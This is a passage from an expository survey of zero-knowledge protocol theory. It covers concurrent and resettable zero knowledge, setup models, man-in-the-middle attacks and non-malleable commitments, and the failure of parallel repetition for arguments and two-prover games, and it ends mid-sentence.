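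In each session, the verifier first proves that it knows the secret for its public key. It then commits to a list of edges. The prover uses the verifier's key to commit to its colours, and anyone who knows the secret can open these commitments to any colours. Finally, the verifier opens the edges and the prover opens the colours at their ends. A simulator that has the secret can commit to dummy colours and open them as needed.

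The simulator obtains the secret by rewinding the verifier's proof, and one secret is enough for every session that uses the same key. Suppose there are 20 keys and a million sessions. The simulator runs the sessions until a verifier completes its proof for a key whose secret is still unknown. It then rewinds until it finds a new secret, and starts again from the beginning. Each restart follows the discovery of a new secret, so the simulator needs at most 21 starts. If V\* could register a new key for every session, each session would need its own rewinding and the nested schedule would again defeat the simulator.

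Seeing the verifier open its edge commitments might help a cheating prover open its own commitments differently, which would break soundness. Canetti and colleagues prevent this by making the prover's commitments much harder to break than the verifier's. If breaking the verifier's commitments takes 2⁸⁰ steps, for example, the prover's must withstand an attack of 2¹⁶⁰ steps. An attacker with that much time could break the verifier's commitments itself, so seeing them opened gives it no real help. The proof therefore assumes that discrete logarithms are hard even for attackers with much more than polynomial time. *Resettably-sound zero-knowledge and its applications* removes this assumption and needs only collision-resistant hash functions.

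An honest verifier also uses the same secret in many sessions, so a cheating prover might learn something in one session that helps it in another. Di Crescenzo, Persiano and Visconti note that soundness has four distinct notions in this model. A verifier that accepts several sessions at once should use a protocol that is sound against overlapping sessions. *Min-Round Resettable Zero-Knowledge In The Public-Key Model* (Micali and Reyzin, 2001) gives a three-round protocol and proves that three rounds are optimal, but the honest verifier may use each key only a limited number of times.

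New verifiers can't simply add keys while sessions are running. One solution is to make each new key wait longer than any session lasts before it can be used. If sessions end within a couple of hours, a new key could become usable after a couple of days. Unlike the delays in the timing model, this wait affects only newcomers. Alternatively, a trusted party can authorise each late key.

### Keys and random strings that everyone shares

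Damgård also gives a protocol that needs only one key for everybody. The key can belong to a third party, such as a certification authority (an organisation that vouches for other people's keys). The authority needn't take part in the proofs or know about them.

In a three-round protocol like Alice's login, valid answers to two challenges after the same first message reveal the secret. Alice now commits to her first message under the shared key instead of sending it openly. After the server sends its challenge, she opens the commitment and answers. The simulator generates the shared key itself, so it also has the private half, which lets it open a commitment to any message. It waits for the challenge, makes up a conversation that fits, and opens the commitment to that conversation's first message. It never rewinds, so the protocol is zero-knowledge under any schedule.

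The verifier must trust that the prover doesn't know the private half of the key, because a prover who did could act like the simulator and prove false statements. The prover must trust that the authority generated the key properly, because commitments under a malformed key may reveal their contents. Reusing the key is safe, and its length doesn't depend on the number of proofs.

However, the prover, Alice, may lose the ability to deny that a session took place. Suppose the verifier computes its challenge by applying a one-way function to Alice's commitment, then shows the transcript to someone else. To produce that transcript without Alice's help, the verifier would seem to need the authority's private key or Alice's secret. If the verifier has a key of its own, Alice can split each committed bit into two random bits whose XOR is the original, and commit to one under the authority's key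 and the other under the verifier's. The verifier could then have faked the transcript using its own private key, so it no longer convinces anyone else.

Non-interactive proofs need only one message, but depend on a random string that both parties trust. Reusing the string is safe in some systems but can leak information in others. Dwork and Sahai point out that zero knowledge also fails if the string is far from uniformly random. A badly chosen string can destroy soundness too. In Feige, Lapidot and Shamir's system, someone who secretly sets r = G(s) can use the seed s to prove any false statement.

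A prover and verifier that have completed the timed preprocessing can generate their own shared random string. The verifier commits to a random string, the prover sends another, and the verifier opens the commitment. The XOR of the two strings is random as long as at least one party is honest. After these three rounds, each proof takes one message.

### Provers that the verifier can reset

All these security arguments depend on the prover having fresh coins for each session, but an ordinary smart card can't always supply them. If the card has no power source of its own, the verifier can disconnect it and restart it with the same coins. Resettable zero-knowledge protocols, defined earlier, stay secure however often the verifier does this.

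The three-colouring protocol isn't resettable zero-knowledge, because the card commits to the same shuffled colouring after every reset. Alice's login with two keys isn't either, because the server can reset her card, send a second challenge and compute her secret exponent, as we did earlier by rewinding Mallory.

Under the standard definition of a proof of knowledge, a verifier that can reset the prover can find the witness by doing what the extractor does. Such a proof can therefore be resettable zero-knowledge only if the witness is easy to compute from the statement alone. *Resettably-sound zero-knowledge and its applications* avoids this obstacle by relaxing the definition to let the extractor use the prover's code, which a verifier can't get by resetting the prover.

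Canetti and colleagues propose that a card identify its owner by proving that a statement is true, without proving knowledge of a witness. For example, Alice could publish x = G(s), where G is a pseudorandom generator, and have her card prove that x is an output of G. If Mallory could later give this proof herself, she would succeed about as often with a random x, since nobody can efficiently tell a random x from an output of G. Soundness rules that out, because a random x is almost never an output of G.

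To withstand resets, the prover computes its coins by applying a secret pseudorandom function to the verifier's messages. The verifier must commit to its edges first, as in Goldreich and Kahan's protocol. If it repeats an old commitment after a reset, it can only open the same edges and gets the same conversation. If it sends a new commitment, the prover uses coins that look new. After committing, the verifier can only choose whether to open the edges or refuse.

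This gives resettable witness indistinguishability in a constant number of rounds. Applying the same method to Richardson and Kilian's preamble gives full resettable zero knowledge, and Kilian and colleagues reduce the rounds to slightly more than log² n. With a public file, a constant number of rounds is enough, and the protocol described above already withstands resets.

Resettable zero knowledge implies concurrent zero knowledge. The full definition of resettable zero knowledge gives the verifier many copies of the prover with independent coins and lets it reset each one. A verifier that uses each copy only once carries out an ordinary concurrent attack, so the lower bounds for concurrent sessions also apply to resettable zero knowledge. Interleaving sessions gives a resetting verifier no extra power, because it can return to an unfinished session by resetting the prover and replaying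 the earlier messages.

### What each setting requires

| Setting | Rounds per proof | Trust required | What breaks if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 3 to 5 | Clocks run at similar speeds; honest replies arrive in time | With bad clocks, sessions can nest and the proof of zero knowledge fails; with late replies, honest sessions stop |
| Timed preprocessing | 3 or 4, after one preprocessing phase per pair | The same, but only during preprocessing | The simulator may not get the verifier's key, so later proofs lose their guarantee of zero knowledge |
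| Preprocessing without clocks | 3, after 3 for preprocessing | All preprocessing ends before the first proof | Late arrivals can make sessions nest again |
| Public file of verifiers' keys | 3 to 5 | The file is complete before the first session | V\* can use a new key in each session, and nesting returns |
| One shared public key | 3 | The key is well formed; the prover doesn't know its private half | A malformed key can expose the witness; a prover with the private half can prove false statements |
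| Shared random string | 1 | The string is random, and nobody has a secret about it | A bad string can destroy secrecy or soundness; reusing a single-use string can leak information |
| Resettable prover without setup | Slightly more than log² n | The key of the prover's pseudorandom function stays secret | The verifier can predict the prover's coins and recover the witness |

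## Preventing relayed proofs: man-in-the-middle attacks and non-malleability

Even a proof that stays zero-knowledge under every schedule can help an attacker who uses it while it is still running. Suppose an amateur plays chess by post against two grandmasters, with White in one game and Black in the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, and the amateur scores one point out of two without knowing any strategy.

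Mallory's relay attack on Alice's login works in the same way, and the two-key scheme doesn't stop it. While Alice logs in to a site that Mallory runs, Mallory passes Alice's messages to the server and the server's challenge to Alice, and the server accepts. One login may be enough for Mallory, though she learns nothing about Alice's exponents and so can't log in again without her.

Bengio, Brassard and colleagues warned that someone can defraud an identification system while acting as the verifier in another session. In *Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol*, Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio considered passports that identify their holders by a zero-knowledge protocol. They argued that if border guards checked a unique physical description of each holder, the security would come from that check and not from zero knowledge. Without such a check, new frauds are possible.

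### Relaying a proof and changing it

Barak (2008), in *Constant-Round Coin-Tossing With a Man in the Middle*, points out that Mallory, an attacker who sits between two honest parties, always has two strategies available. She can forward every message unchanged, which makes her equivalent to a wire, or she can play each session honestly and ignore the other. The designer aims to make every other strategy useless to her.

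No protocol can detect an attacker who forwards messages unchanged, so the only remedy is to make a forwarded proof useless. Each proof can carry a tag that names the prover and the intended verifier. If Alice's proof has the tag "Alice to Mallory's shop", a bank that expects "Alice to the bank" will reject it. If Mallory pretends to be the bank, the tags match, but then Alice did intend to log in there. To stop Mallory from taking over the connection afterwards, the tag can also include the connection's encryption keys. Mallory's connections to Alice and to the bank use different keys, so the bank will reject the forwarded proof.

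Simply writing the tag on each message isn't enough, since Mallory can replace it. She may also be able to change the proof itself. Suppose Alice has a single key y = gˢ and proves that she knows s, using the same kind of three-round protocol as before. Mallory publishes the key y′ = y·g², whose exponent is s + 2. She doesn't know this exponent, but she can "prove" that she does. With p = 23, g = 2 and s = 3, the two keys are y = 8 and y′ = 9, and the proofs go as follows:

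1. Alice picks r = 5 and sends a = gʳ = 9. Mallory forwards it.
2. The server sends the challenge c = 4. Mallory forwards it.
3. Alice answers z = r + cs = 6 modulo 11. Mallory adds 2c and sends z′ = 3.

The server checks that g^z′ equals a·y′^c, and both sides are 8. Adding Mallory's name to the messages would not prevent the attack. The attack also works if the only challenges are 0 and 1, in which case each run of the protocol is zero-knowledge.

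Commitments have the same weakness. *Non-Malleability* includes an example from Dwork and Naor in which Alice and Bob want a fair coin toss. Each encrypts a random bit for a judge, who decrypts both bits and announces their XOR. Bob goes second. If he can turn Alice's encryption into another encryption of the same bit, he can make the result 0, and if he can turn it into an encryption of the opposite bit, he can make the result 1. He can do both with Goldwasser and Micali's encryption scheme, even though it keeps Alice's bit secret. Making Bob prove that he knows his bit may not help, because he may be able to alter Alice's proof too.

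In *Non-Malleable Cryptography*, Dolev, Dwork and Naor introduced non-malleability, which rules out such changes, and constructed non-malleable encryption, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs.

### What Mallory could have proved alone

Call Alice's proof to Mallory the left session and Mallory's proof to the server the right session. Alice proves x, and Mallory proves a statement x̃ of her choice. The protocol is non-malleable zero-knowledge if for every efficient Mallory there is an efficient simulator that receives x and Mallory's auxiliary input, but no witness for x, and outputs a view and a string w̃ such that:

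- no efficient test can distinguish the view from what Mallory sees in the two real sessions;
- if the server accepts in this view and the two tags differ, w̃ is a witness for x̃, except with negligible probability.

Mallory could run this simulator herself, obtain w̃ and prove x̃ without Alice, so Alice's session has not helped her. If Mallory tries to prove Alice's own statement under a different tag, the simulator has to find a witness for x from x alone. When such witnesses are hard to find, Mallory almost always fails.

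The definition requires both simulation and extraction because neither alone rules out the attack on Alice's key. An ordinary extractor rewinds Mallory and sends a second challenge. With c = 7 instead of 4, Mallory's answer becomes z′ = 7, and the extractor computes (7 − 3)/(7 − 4) = 5 modulo 11, which is the exponent of y′. But Mallory has to forward the new challenge to Alice, who then answers two challenges after the same first message, which also reveals s. The extraction therefore shows only that Alice and Mallory together know the exponent.

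A simulator in Alice's place can't answer the second challenge without a witness. It could rewind Mallory and send a different first message on the left, but that might also change Mallory's first message on the right, and the extractor needs two answers to the same first message. A security proof therefore has to show that there is a point where the extractor can rewind the right session without the simulator having to give a second answer on the left.

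### Letting an identity set the order of messages

Dolev and colleagues guarantee such a moment by having the bits of the prover's identity determine the order of its messages. Lin, Pass and Venkitasubramaniam, in *Concurrent Non-malleable Commitments from Any One-way Function*, use this technique in a simpler protocol. To commit to a value v, the parties proceed as follows:

1. The receiver picks a random r and sends s = f(r), where f is a one-way function.
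2. The sender sends an ordinary commitment to v.
3. The sender gives a series of three-message witness-indistinguishable proofs that "I know the value in my commitment, or I know an r with f(r) = s".

As before, α is the first message of a proof, β is the challenge and γ is the answer. Answers to two different challenges after the same α reveal the witness. Mallory can't invert f, so her witness is the value she committed to.

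The sender groups the proofs in pairs. In a sequential pair, the first proof ends before the second begins. In a nested pair, the sender starts an outer proof, completes an inner one, and only then receives the outer challenge. For each 0 in its identity, the sender gives a sequential pair followed by a nested pair, and for each 1 it reverses this order. Suppose that Alice's identity is 0110 and Mallory's is 0100:

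| Bit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (0110) | sequential, nested | nested, sequential | nested, sequential | sequential, nested |
| Mallory (0100) | sequential, nested | nested, sequential | sequential, nested | sequential, nested |

Each of them gives 16 proofs. For Mallory to use Alice's answers throughout, she has to match her proofs with Alice's one by one. She waits for the server's challenge, puts a challenge to Alice, and uses the reply. This works until the third bit. In the second pair for that bit, Alice's proofs are sequential and Mallory's are nested:

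| Step | Alice proves to Mallory | Mallory proves to the server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First proof: α | |
| 2 | | Outer proof: α; inner proof: α |
| 3 | | Inner proof: β |
| 4 | First proof: β | |
| 5 | First proof: γ | |
| 6 | | Inner proof: γ |
| 7 | Second proof: α | |
| 8 | | Outer proof: β |
| 9 | Second proof: β, then γ | |
| 10 | | Outer proof: γ |

Mallory sends the α of her outer proof in step 2, before Alice's second proof exists, so she can't have copied it from there. We can rewind her to the end of step 4 and send a different outer challenge in step 8. On the left, she needs Alice's answer from step 5, which hasn't changed, and a second proof, which we can have Alice start again from its first message, so Alice never has to answer two challenges after the same α. Once Mallory answers, we have her answers to two different challenges in the outer proof and can compute the value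 she committed to.

If Mallory's value depended on Alice's value v, we would have learned something about v from Alice's commitment and some extra proofs. But the commitment hides v, and anyone who knew r could have given the proofs without knowing v. Mallory's value must therefore be independent of v.

The first pair for the third bit doesn't help, because Mallory can match her own sequential proofs to Alice's nested ones. Each bit therefore needs both kinds of pair, so that wherever two identities differ, one of the two positions has a sequential pair on the left and a nested pair on the right.

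Mallory may also refuse to answer after a rewind, or change her schedule. We need to rewind from a given point only if the original run gets through the proof safely, and each new attempt succeeds with at least the same probability as the original run. So the expected number of new attempts per point is at most one.

The disadvantage is the number of rounds, which is 8l + 2 for an identity of l bits if the sender combines consecutive messages. The four-bit example needs 34 rounds, and a 128-bit identity needs 1,026, which take about 103 seconds if each message takes a tenth of a second.

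The sender can shorten this by splitting v into 128 random strings whose XOR is v and committing to all of them in parallel. The commitment to string i uses an eight-bit identity made up of the number i and the i-th bit of the sender's identity. If Mallory's identity differs from Alice's in bit i, Mallory's i-th commitment has an identity that none of Alice's commitments use. This version takes 66 rounds, or 6.6 seconds, but the number of proofs rises from 512 to 4,096. Lin and colleagues prove it secure only for one session on each side.

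### From logarithmic to constant rounds

Barak's protocol, first presented in 2002, was the first to need only a constant number of rounds without trusted setup. It begins with a coin toss that gives each session a random string. Mallory can either make the two strings identical or leave them independent, and these options correspond to the two strategies that no protocol can prevent. The parties then use a non-malleable protocol designed for shared random strings. The security proof of the coin toss uses the attacker's code, as Barak's zero-knowledge protocol does. In 2005 Barak found an error in the proof for attackers with built-in advice, but a change to one of the definitions repaired it.

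The order of messages matters less here than in concurrent zero knowledge. Barak first handles an attacker who sends each message in one session as soon as the corresponding message arrives in the other, then gives a general method for extending the security to all schedules. Dolev and colleagues take the opposite approach and design their protocol to force the two sessions out of synchronization.

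In 2005 Rafael Pass and Alon Rosen built constant-round non-malleable protocols from a weaker assumption and with a much simpler proof, though the proof still uses the attacker's code. Lin and Pass then showed in *Constant-round Non-Malleable Commitments from Any One-Way Function* (2010) that one-way functions are enough for both commitments and zero-knowledge arguments for NP. Vipul Goyal independently showed that one-way functions are enough.

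*An Algebraic Approach to Non-Malleability* (Goyal, Richelson and colleagues, 2014) reduced the number of rounds to four. The sender commits to its message m and to random numbers r₁, …, rₙ, receives challenges α₁, …, αₙ, and answers each αᵢ with rᵢαᵢ + m. The sender also proves in zero knowledge that the answers are correct. The sender's identity determines a list of tags t₁, …, tₙ, and challenge αᵢ is a number from 1 to 2^tᵢ.

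If Mallory's tag in some position is larger than Alice's, at least half of the challenges she may receive are too large to forward to Alice. An error-correcting code makes the tags of any two identities differ in many positions, so that Mallory's tag is larger in a fixed fraction of them. With 40 such positions, she can copy all the challenges with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰. To handle attackers who do more than copy, the extractor rewinds Mallory twice and answers her challenges on the left at random, since it doesn't have m. It then looks for a position where her three answers lie on a straight line, whose constant term is her message.

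| Protocol | Rounds | Assumption | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolev and colleagues | Order of log n | One-way functions | Rounds grow with the length of identities |
| Barak | Constant | Trapdoor permutations, and hash functions that resist attackers of nearly exponential size | Very inefficient |
| Pass and Rosen | Constant | Collision-resistant hash functions | Very inefficient |
| Lin and Pass | Constant | One-way functions | Proves statements about the one-way function's code, with a large overhead |
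| Goyal (2011) | Constant | One-way functions | Long messages |
| Goyal and colleagues (2014) | 4 | One-way functions | More difficult security proof |

The four-round non-malleable zero-knowledge argument needs no more rounds than the best ordinary arguments from one-way functions. For commitments, *Textbook Non-Malleable Commitments*, by Goyal, Omkant Pandey and Silas Richelson, gives a three-round scheme with a public-coin receiver. Pass had shown that two-round schemes can't be proved secure from standard assumptions using black-box proofs. Later two-round schemes assume that certain problems are hard even for attackers with much more than polynomial time.

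Quantum attackers need separate treatment because measuring a quantum state can disturb it, so an extractor can't simply read Mallory's answer and rewind her. *Non-malleable Commitments Against Quantum Attacks* gives the first commitments that resist such attackers under every schedule. Earlier work covered only attackers who keep the two sessions in step. Later constructions reduced the number of rounds to a constant and assumed only one-way functions that quantum computers can't invert.

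### Many sessions on both sides

A protocol that is non-malleable with one session on each side may fail with more. If Alice commits to v, for example, Mallory might be able to commit to a random string u in one session and to u XOR v in another. Each of Mallory's values is independent of v, but together they determine it. Lin and colleagues proved that a commitment scheme that is secure with one left session and many right sessions is also secure with many on both sides. Their 1,026-round protocol and Lin and Pass's constant-round protocol both have this property. Newer schemes achieve it in four rounds from one-way functions, or in three from standard number-theoretic assumptions.

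Concurrent non-malleability is harder to achieve for proofs than for commitments. In *Concurrent Non-Malleable Zero Knowledge*, Barak, Prabhakaran and Sahai (2006) gave the first protocol that achieves it without setup, for an attacker in any polynomial number of sessions with honest provers and honest verifiers. The simulator is given the statements that the honest provers will prove, but no witnesses. It must produce a transcript of all the sessions and a witness for every statement that the attacker gets an honest verifier to accept.

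Their protocol combines the preamble of Prabhakaran, Rosen and Sahai with a non-malleable commitment. The preamble's simulator rewinds the attacker according to its timetable, but a non-malleable commitment may lose its security against someone who can rewind the honest parties. Extracting Mallory's witnesses also requires additional rewinding. Barak and colleagues overcome both problems with a statistically zero-knowledge version of the preamble protocol and a hybrid argument that depends on the details of the timetable.

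The protocol takes slightly more than n rounds if one-to-one one-way functions exist. If collision-resistant hash functions exist, it takes slightly more than log n rounds, which is close to the minimum for black-box concurrent zero knowledge. The protocol served mainly to prove that such protocols exist, since the parties have to translate their statements into an NP-complete problem. A later method avoids this translation by adding concurrent non-malleability to efficient proofs for particular statements. It adds slightly more than log n rounds.

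Pass and Rosen's result on constant-round concurrent commitments covers many overlapping commitments but not the messages that open them. It therefore doesn't imply that using such a commitment inside a standard zero-knowledge protocol gives a constant-round protocol that resists concurrent man-in-the-middle attacks. Such a protocol would also have been a constant-round concurrent zero-knowledge protocol, which nobody had at the time.

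The 2006 theorem assumes that the honest provers' statements and witnesses, which may be related to one another, are fixed before the sessions start. Mallory can choose her own statements during the sessions. If honest provers choose later statements based on the results of earlier sessions, Yehuda Lindell proved that concurrent non-malleable zero knowledge is impossible without setup, however many rounds the protocol has. A system that lets provers do this needs a shared reference string, timing assumptions or a simulator that takes more than polynomial time.

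## Lowering the chance of a false proof: when parallel repetition fails

Copying messages between sessions can also defeat a standard way of making proofs more convincing. Many protocols have a large soundness error, such as 1/2, so designers run n copies and have the verifier accept only if every copy succeeds. If a cheating prover's results in different copies were independent, this would reduce an error of p to pⁿ, so twenty copies would reduce an error of 1/2 to about one in a million. But when the copies run in parallel, the prover sees a message from every verifier before it answers any of them, and it may be able to make all the copies succeed or fail together.

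Running the copies in sequence is safe for both proofs and arguments. If a prover could pass some session with probability greater than p after passing all the earlier ones, it could play the earlier sessions by itself, retrying until it passed them, and then beat the limit p against a real verifier. Pietrzak and Wikström (2007), in *Parallel Repetition of Computationally Sound Protocols Revisited*, credit the result for arguments to Ivan Damgård and Birgit Pfitzmann.

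This reasoning requires the prover to run the verifier's program, so it doesn't apply if the verifiers share a secret. For example, suppose every verifier holds the same secret bit and accepts anyone who sends it. A prover who guesses the bit correctly can convince all of them, so the error stays at 1/2 however many sessions there are.

### Why parallel copies of a proof multiply the error

If one copy of an interactive proof has error p, then n parallel copies have error exactly pⁿ. Goldreich (2023), in *On parallel repetition of interactive proof systems*, proves this by drawing all possible conversations about a false statement as a tree. A complete conversation has value 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects. Goldreich then works backwards from these values. Where the verifier speaks next, the value is the average over its possible messages. Where the prover speaks next, the value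 is the largest over its possible messages, because a prover with unlimited computing power can find the best one. The value at the start of the tree is p.

With two copies, each position in the combined tree is a pair of positions, one from each copy. Its value is always the product of the two separate values. This is true at the end, because both verifiers have to accept, and it remains true as we work backwards:

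- Suppose the prover speaks next, with options worth 0.3 and 0.5 in one copy and 0.2 and 0.4 in the other. The best of the four combinations is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the prover should simply make its best move in each copy.
- Suppose the verifiers speak next, with equally likely messages worth 0.2 and 0.6 in one copy and 0.1 and 0.5 in the other. The four products average 0.12, which is the product of the separate averages, 0.4 and 0.3.

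The same argument covers copies that prove different statements, in which case the errors of the individual copies multiply.

If an honest prover sometimes fails, the verifier can't insist that every copy succeed, so it accepts if a majority do. Goldreich shows that if each copy has error at most 1/2 − δ, the verifier accepts a false statement in a majority of n copies with probability at most exp(−2δ²n). For an error of 1/3, this bound requires 500 copies to get below 2⁻⁴⁰, compared with 26 if every copy has to succeed. Goldreich conjectures that the prover's best strategy is still to play each copy separately, but the bound doesn't depend on that conjecture.

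### Using one verifier against another

In *Does parallel repetition reduce the error in computationally sound protocols?* (1997), Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor say that people seem to have assumed that parallel copies also reduce the error of arguments. They give four-round arguments for which this is false. The simplest version tests whether the prover holds the private key for a public encryption key, and the encryption must be non-malleable.

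1. The verifier picks a random bit b and sends an encryption B of it.
2. The prover decrypts B and sends its own encryption C of the same bit.
3. The verifier opens B, revealing b and the coins it used to encrypt it.
4. The prover opens C in the same way. The verifier accepts if C differs from B and contains the same bit.

Mallory doesn't have the private key. She has to send C before she learns b, and she can't make a suitable C out of B, so in a single session she succeeds only half the time. Against two verifiers at once, she swaps their ciphertexts:

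| Round | Session 1 | Session 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verifier sends B₁ | Verifier sends B₂ |
| 2 | Mallory sends B₂ | Mallory sends B₁ |
| 3 | Verifier opens B₁ | Verifier opens B₂ |
| 4 | Mallory repeats the opening of B₂ | Mallory repeats the opening of B₁ |

Both verifiers accept if b₁ = b₂, which happens with probability 1/2. Two independent guesses would both succeed with probability only 1/4. Mallory's chance in each session is still 1/2, but now she wins both sessions or loses both.

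This is consistent with the result for proofs. A prover with unlimited computing power could break the encryption and read b, so one copy and two copies both have error 1 against such a prover. A version that is sound against unlimited provers would need a different commitment scheme for each party, as in Richardson and Kilian's preamble. Mallory could not then pass off a verifier's commitment as her own, and two copies would have an error of 1/4.

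### When no number of copies is enough

More copies of this protocol still lower Mallory's chance of cheating, but by less than one would expect. With 20 copies, she can pair up the verifiers and convince all of them with probability 2⁻¹⁰ instead of 2⁻²⁰. Bellare and colleagues therefore give a different protocol for each number of copies k. In round 2, the prover sends k − 1 ciphertexts whose bits add up to b modulo 2. Against k verifiers, Mallory sends each one the other k − 1 verifiers' ciphertexts. Every verifier then accepts if the sum of all k bits is even, so she convinces all of them with probability 1/2.

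Pietrzak and Wikström found this example unconvincing because the messages get longer as k grows. Parallel repetition can also fail for two-prover proofs with such long messages, so the length might be the cause. A designer could also run more than k copies. Bellare and colleagues also had a protocol with fixed-length messages, but it needs an artificial oracle that all parties can query. That protocol rules out a black-box proof that parallel repetition works for all four-round arguments, but not other kinds of proof.

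Pietrzak and Wikström settled the question with a single eight-round argument whose error stays above a constant for any polynomial number of copies. The prover chooses k itself and sends only a hash of its list of ciphertexts. It then gives a universal argument, the tool from Barak's zero-knowledge protocol, that it knows a suitable list, so the verifier's work stays small however long the list is. The verifier picks a number from 0 to 16 instead of a bit, and all the numbers must add up to 0 modulo 17. Mallory again sends each verifier the others' ciphertexts, now in hashed form, and convinces all of them with probability about 1/17.

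One session has an error below 3/4, assuming that the hash function and the encryption resist attackers with slightly more than polynomial time. A hundred sessions in sequence would reduce the error to less than 10⁻¹² but take 800 rounds. A hundred parallel sessions take eight rounds, but Mallory still succeeds about 6% of the time. Pietrzak and Wikström also have a four-round version, but it needs a mathematical group in which inverses are hard to compute, and they knew of no suitable group.

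If the verifiers share a secret key, parallel repetition can make the error much worse. In another of Pietrzak and Wikström's protocols, the verifier encrypts a random bit and the prover must name it. Before answering, the prover may have the verifier decrypt any other ciphertext. In a single session this doesn't help Mallory, and in n sequential sessions her chance of success is about 2⁻ⁿ. In parallel sessions, she asks each verifier to decrypt the next verifier's ciphertext. She learns every bit and convinces all the verifiers almost every time, so the error rises from 1/2 to nearly 1.

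### Which arguments are safe to repeat in parallel

To prove that parallel repetition works for a protocol, we turn a prover that can beat n verifiers at once into one that can beat a single verifier. The new prover works like the one in the lower bound for public-coin zero knowledge, with the real verifier placed at random among n − 1 imaginary ones. It must choose the imaginary verifiers' messages so that all n verifiers are likely to accept, and it tests each choice by making up replies from all of them, including the real one.

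In the ciphertext example, this would mean finding an imaginary B₂ that contains the same bit as the real B₁. An efficient prover, unlike one with unlimited computing power, can't check whether it has succeeded, because it can't compute an opening of B₁.

If the protocol is public-coin, the real verifier's future messages are random strings, so anyone can generate them. Håstad, Pass and colleagues use this in *An Efficient Parallel Repetition Theorem* to prove that parallel repetition works for every public-coin argument. Their prover generates random continuations until it finds one in which all the verifiers accept, then takes its next messages from that continuation. The real verifier chooses its messages without regard to whether the verifiers will accept, but Raz's lemma again shows that the difference is small for most positions.

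Suppose Mallory could convince 2,000 public-coin verifiers at once with probability 2⁻²⁰. The bound of Håstad and colleagues implies that she could then convince a single verifier with probability at least 0.77. Her attack is therefore impossible if the protocol has an error of 1/2. The bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds. Their results also cover provers who interleave the sessions in any order, so the verifiers don't have to synchronize the copies.

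The verifier may even have a secret key, as long as each copy has its own key and uses it only to decide whether to accept. In the decryption protocol above, the copies share a key, which also affects the verifier's messages.

Bellare and colleagues proved that parallel repetition works for all arguments with up to three rounds, even if the verifier's coins are secret. In a three-round protocol that starts with the prover, the verifier sends only one message, so there are no later messages to make up. The new prover still can't tell whether the real verifier will accept, but it can make a good guess from how many of the imaginary verifiers accept.

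*A Tight Parallel Repetition Theorem for Partially Simulatable Interactive Arguments* (Berman, Haitner and Tsfadia, 2021) reports that later work improved the rate to pⁿ for both three-round and public-coin arguments. However, no general theorem guarantees that an argument's error keeps falling once it is negligible, and adding copies can't make up for keys that are too short.

### Letting the verifier stop early

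Haitner's *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument* gives a simple fix for all other arguments. Suppose a protocol has m exchanges, each consisting of a message from the verifier and a reply. Before each of its messages, the verifier stops and accepts with probability 1/(2m), and otherwise continues as usual.

Stopping early never hurts an honest prover, but it makes a single session less sound. The verifier stops early in at most half of all sessions, so a soundness error of p rises to at most (1 + p)/2. For example, an error of 1/2 becomes at most 3/4.

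The random stops make the verifiers less predictable, as Haitner explains in a talk, so copying from one verifier to another becomes risky. The ciphertext protocol has two exchanges, so each verifier stops with probability 1/4 before each of its two messages. Suppose Mallory has swapped the ciphertexts and verifier 1 then stops. It never opens B₁, so Mallory can't open the copy she sent to verifier 2, and she fails there unless verifier 2 also stops.

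Across all cases, swapping the ciphertexts now convinces both verifiers with probability 0.49, while guessing separately in each session succeeds with probability 0.52, so Mallory no longer gains anything by swapping. But two repaired copies are no better than one original copy, so the repair is useful only when there are many copies.

The security proof also depends on these stops. When the new prover tests a choice of messages, it assumes that the real verifier will stop right after the current exchange, so it doesn't have to make up that verifier's later messages. With 1,000 verifiers and four exchanges, about 100 verifiers stop at each point anyway, so one more stopping hardly affects the outcome.

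Haitner's original analysis required a very large number of copies. Leaving out constant factors, the error after n copies was at most

p^((1 − p)·n/m⁴).

Berman and colleagues improved this to p^(n/m), for a verifier that stops with probability 1/m in each exchange. For an eight-round protocol with p = 1/2 and m = 4, reducing the error to 2⁻⁴⁰ takes on the order of 160 copies by the new bound and 20,000 by the old one. A public-coin protocol with the same initial error needs 40. They also constructed a protocol for which p^(n/m) is the true rate, so a better analysis can't remove the factor m. They left open whether some other change to the verifier could do better without adding rounds.

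The repair changes only the verifier's program and adds no rounds. Zero knowledge is a property of the prover, so the early stops don't weaken it, although running copies in parallel may still break it for the reasons given earlier. The repair does require more communication and computation, since the parties have to run about m times as many copies as they would with a public-coin protocol.

Kai-Min Chung and Feng-Hao Liu found another repair that achieves the ideal rate pⁿ. It uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets people compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The parties must run every step of the original protocol under encryption, which Berman and colleagues consider highly impractical. They also point out that the converted protocol may lose other guarantees of the original, such as fairness. The method can't be used if the verifier is a sealed device whose program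 nobody can see.

### Two provers who can't talk to each other

Some proofs use several provers who may agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate once the questions arrive. The verifier can then check their answers against each other. *Communication for Generating Correlation* (2019) describes such a test for three-colouring. The verifier asks each of two provers for the colour of one vertex. Their colours must match if they get the same vertex and differ if they get neighbouring ones. The provers can pass every time only if the graph has a three-colouring. If a large graph has none, they may still pass almost every time, so the verifier has to repeat the test.

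Each prover receives a question and gives one answer, so the test takes two rounds. The provers' highest possible probability of passing is called the value of the game, which for a false statement is the soundness error. In this setting, parallel repetition can fail even against provers with unlimited computing power.

Uriel Feige gave a very small example in 1991. Alice receives a random bit x and Bob receives a random bit y. Each answers 0 or 1, or passes. They win if exactly one passes and the other names the passing player's bit.

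Alice and Bob can win half the time if Alice always passes and Bob always answers 0. *Guess your neighbor's input* (Schmidt, Storgaard and colleagues, 2025) shows why they can't do better. In any fixed strategy, exactly one player passes on zero, two or all four of the question pairs. If the number is zero or two, they win on at most half of the pairs. If it is four, one player always passes and the other has to guess a random bit, which succeeds half the time.

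In two parallel copies, Alice receives x₁ and x₂, and Bob receives y₁ and y₂. They answer as follows:

| | Alice | Bob | They win if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | passes | answers y₂ | y₂ = x₁ |
| Copy 2 | answers x₁ | passes | x₁ = y₂ |

The condition is the same in both copies, so they win both with probability 1/2. As with the swapped ciphertexts, each guess is no more likely to be right than before, but the two guesses are always right or wrong together.

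Schmidt and colleagues calculated what happens with more copies. They also considered players who share entangled quantum particles, which can make their answers more strongly correlated but can't carry messages:

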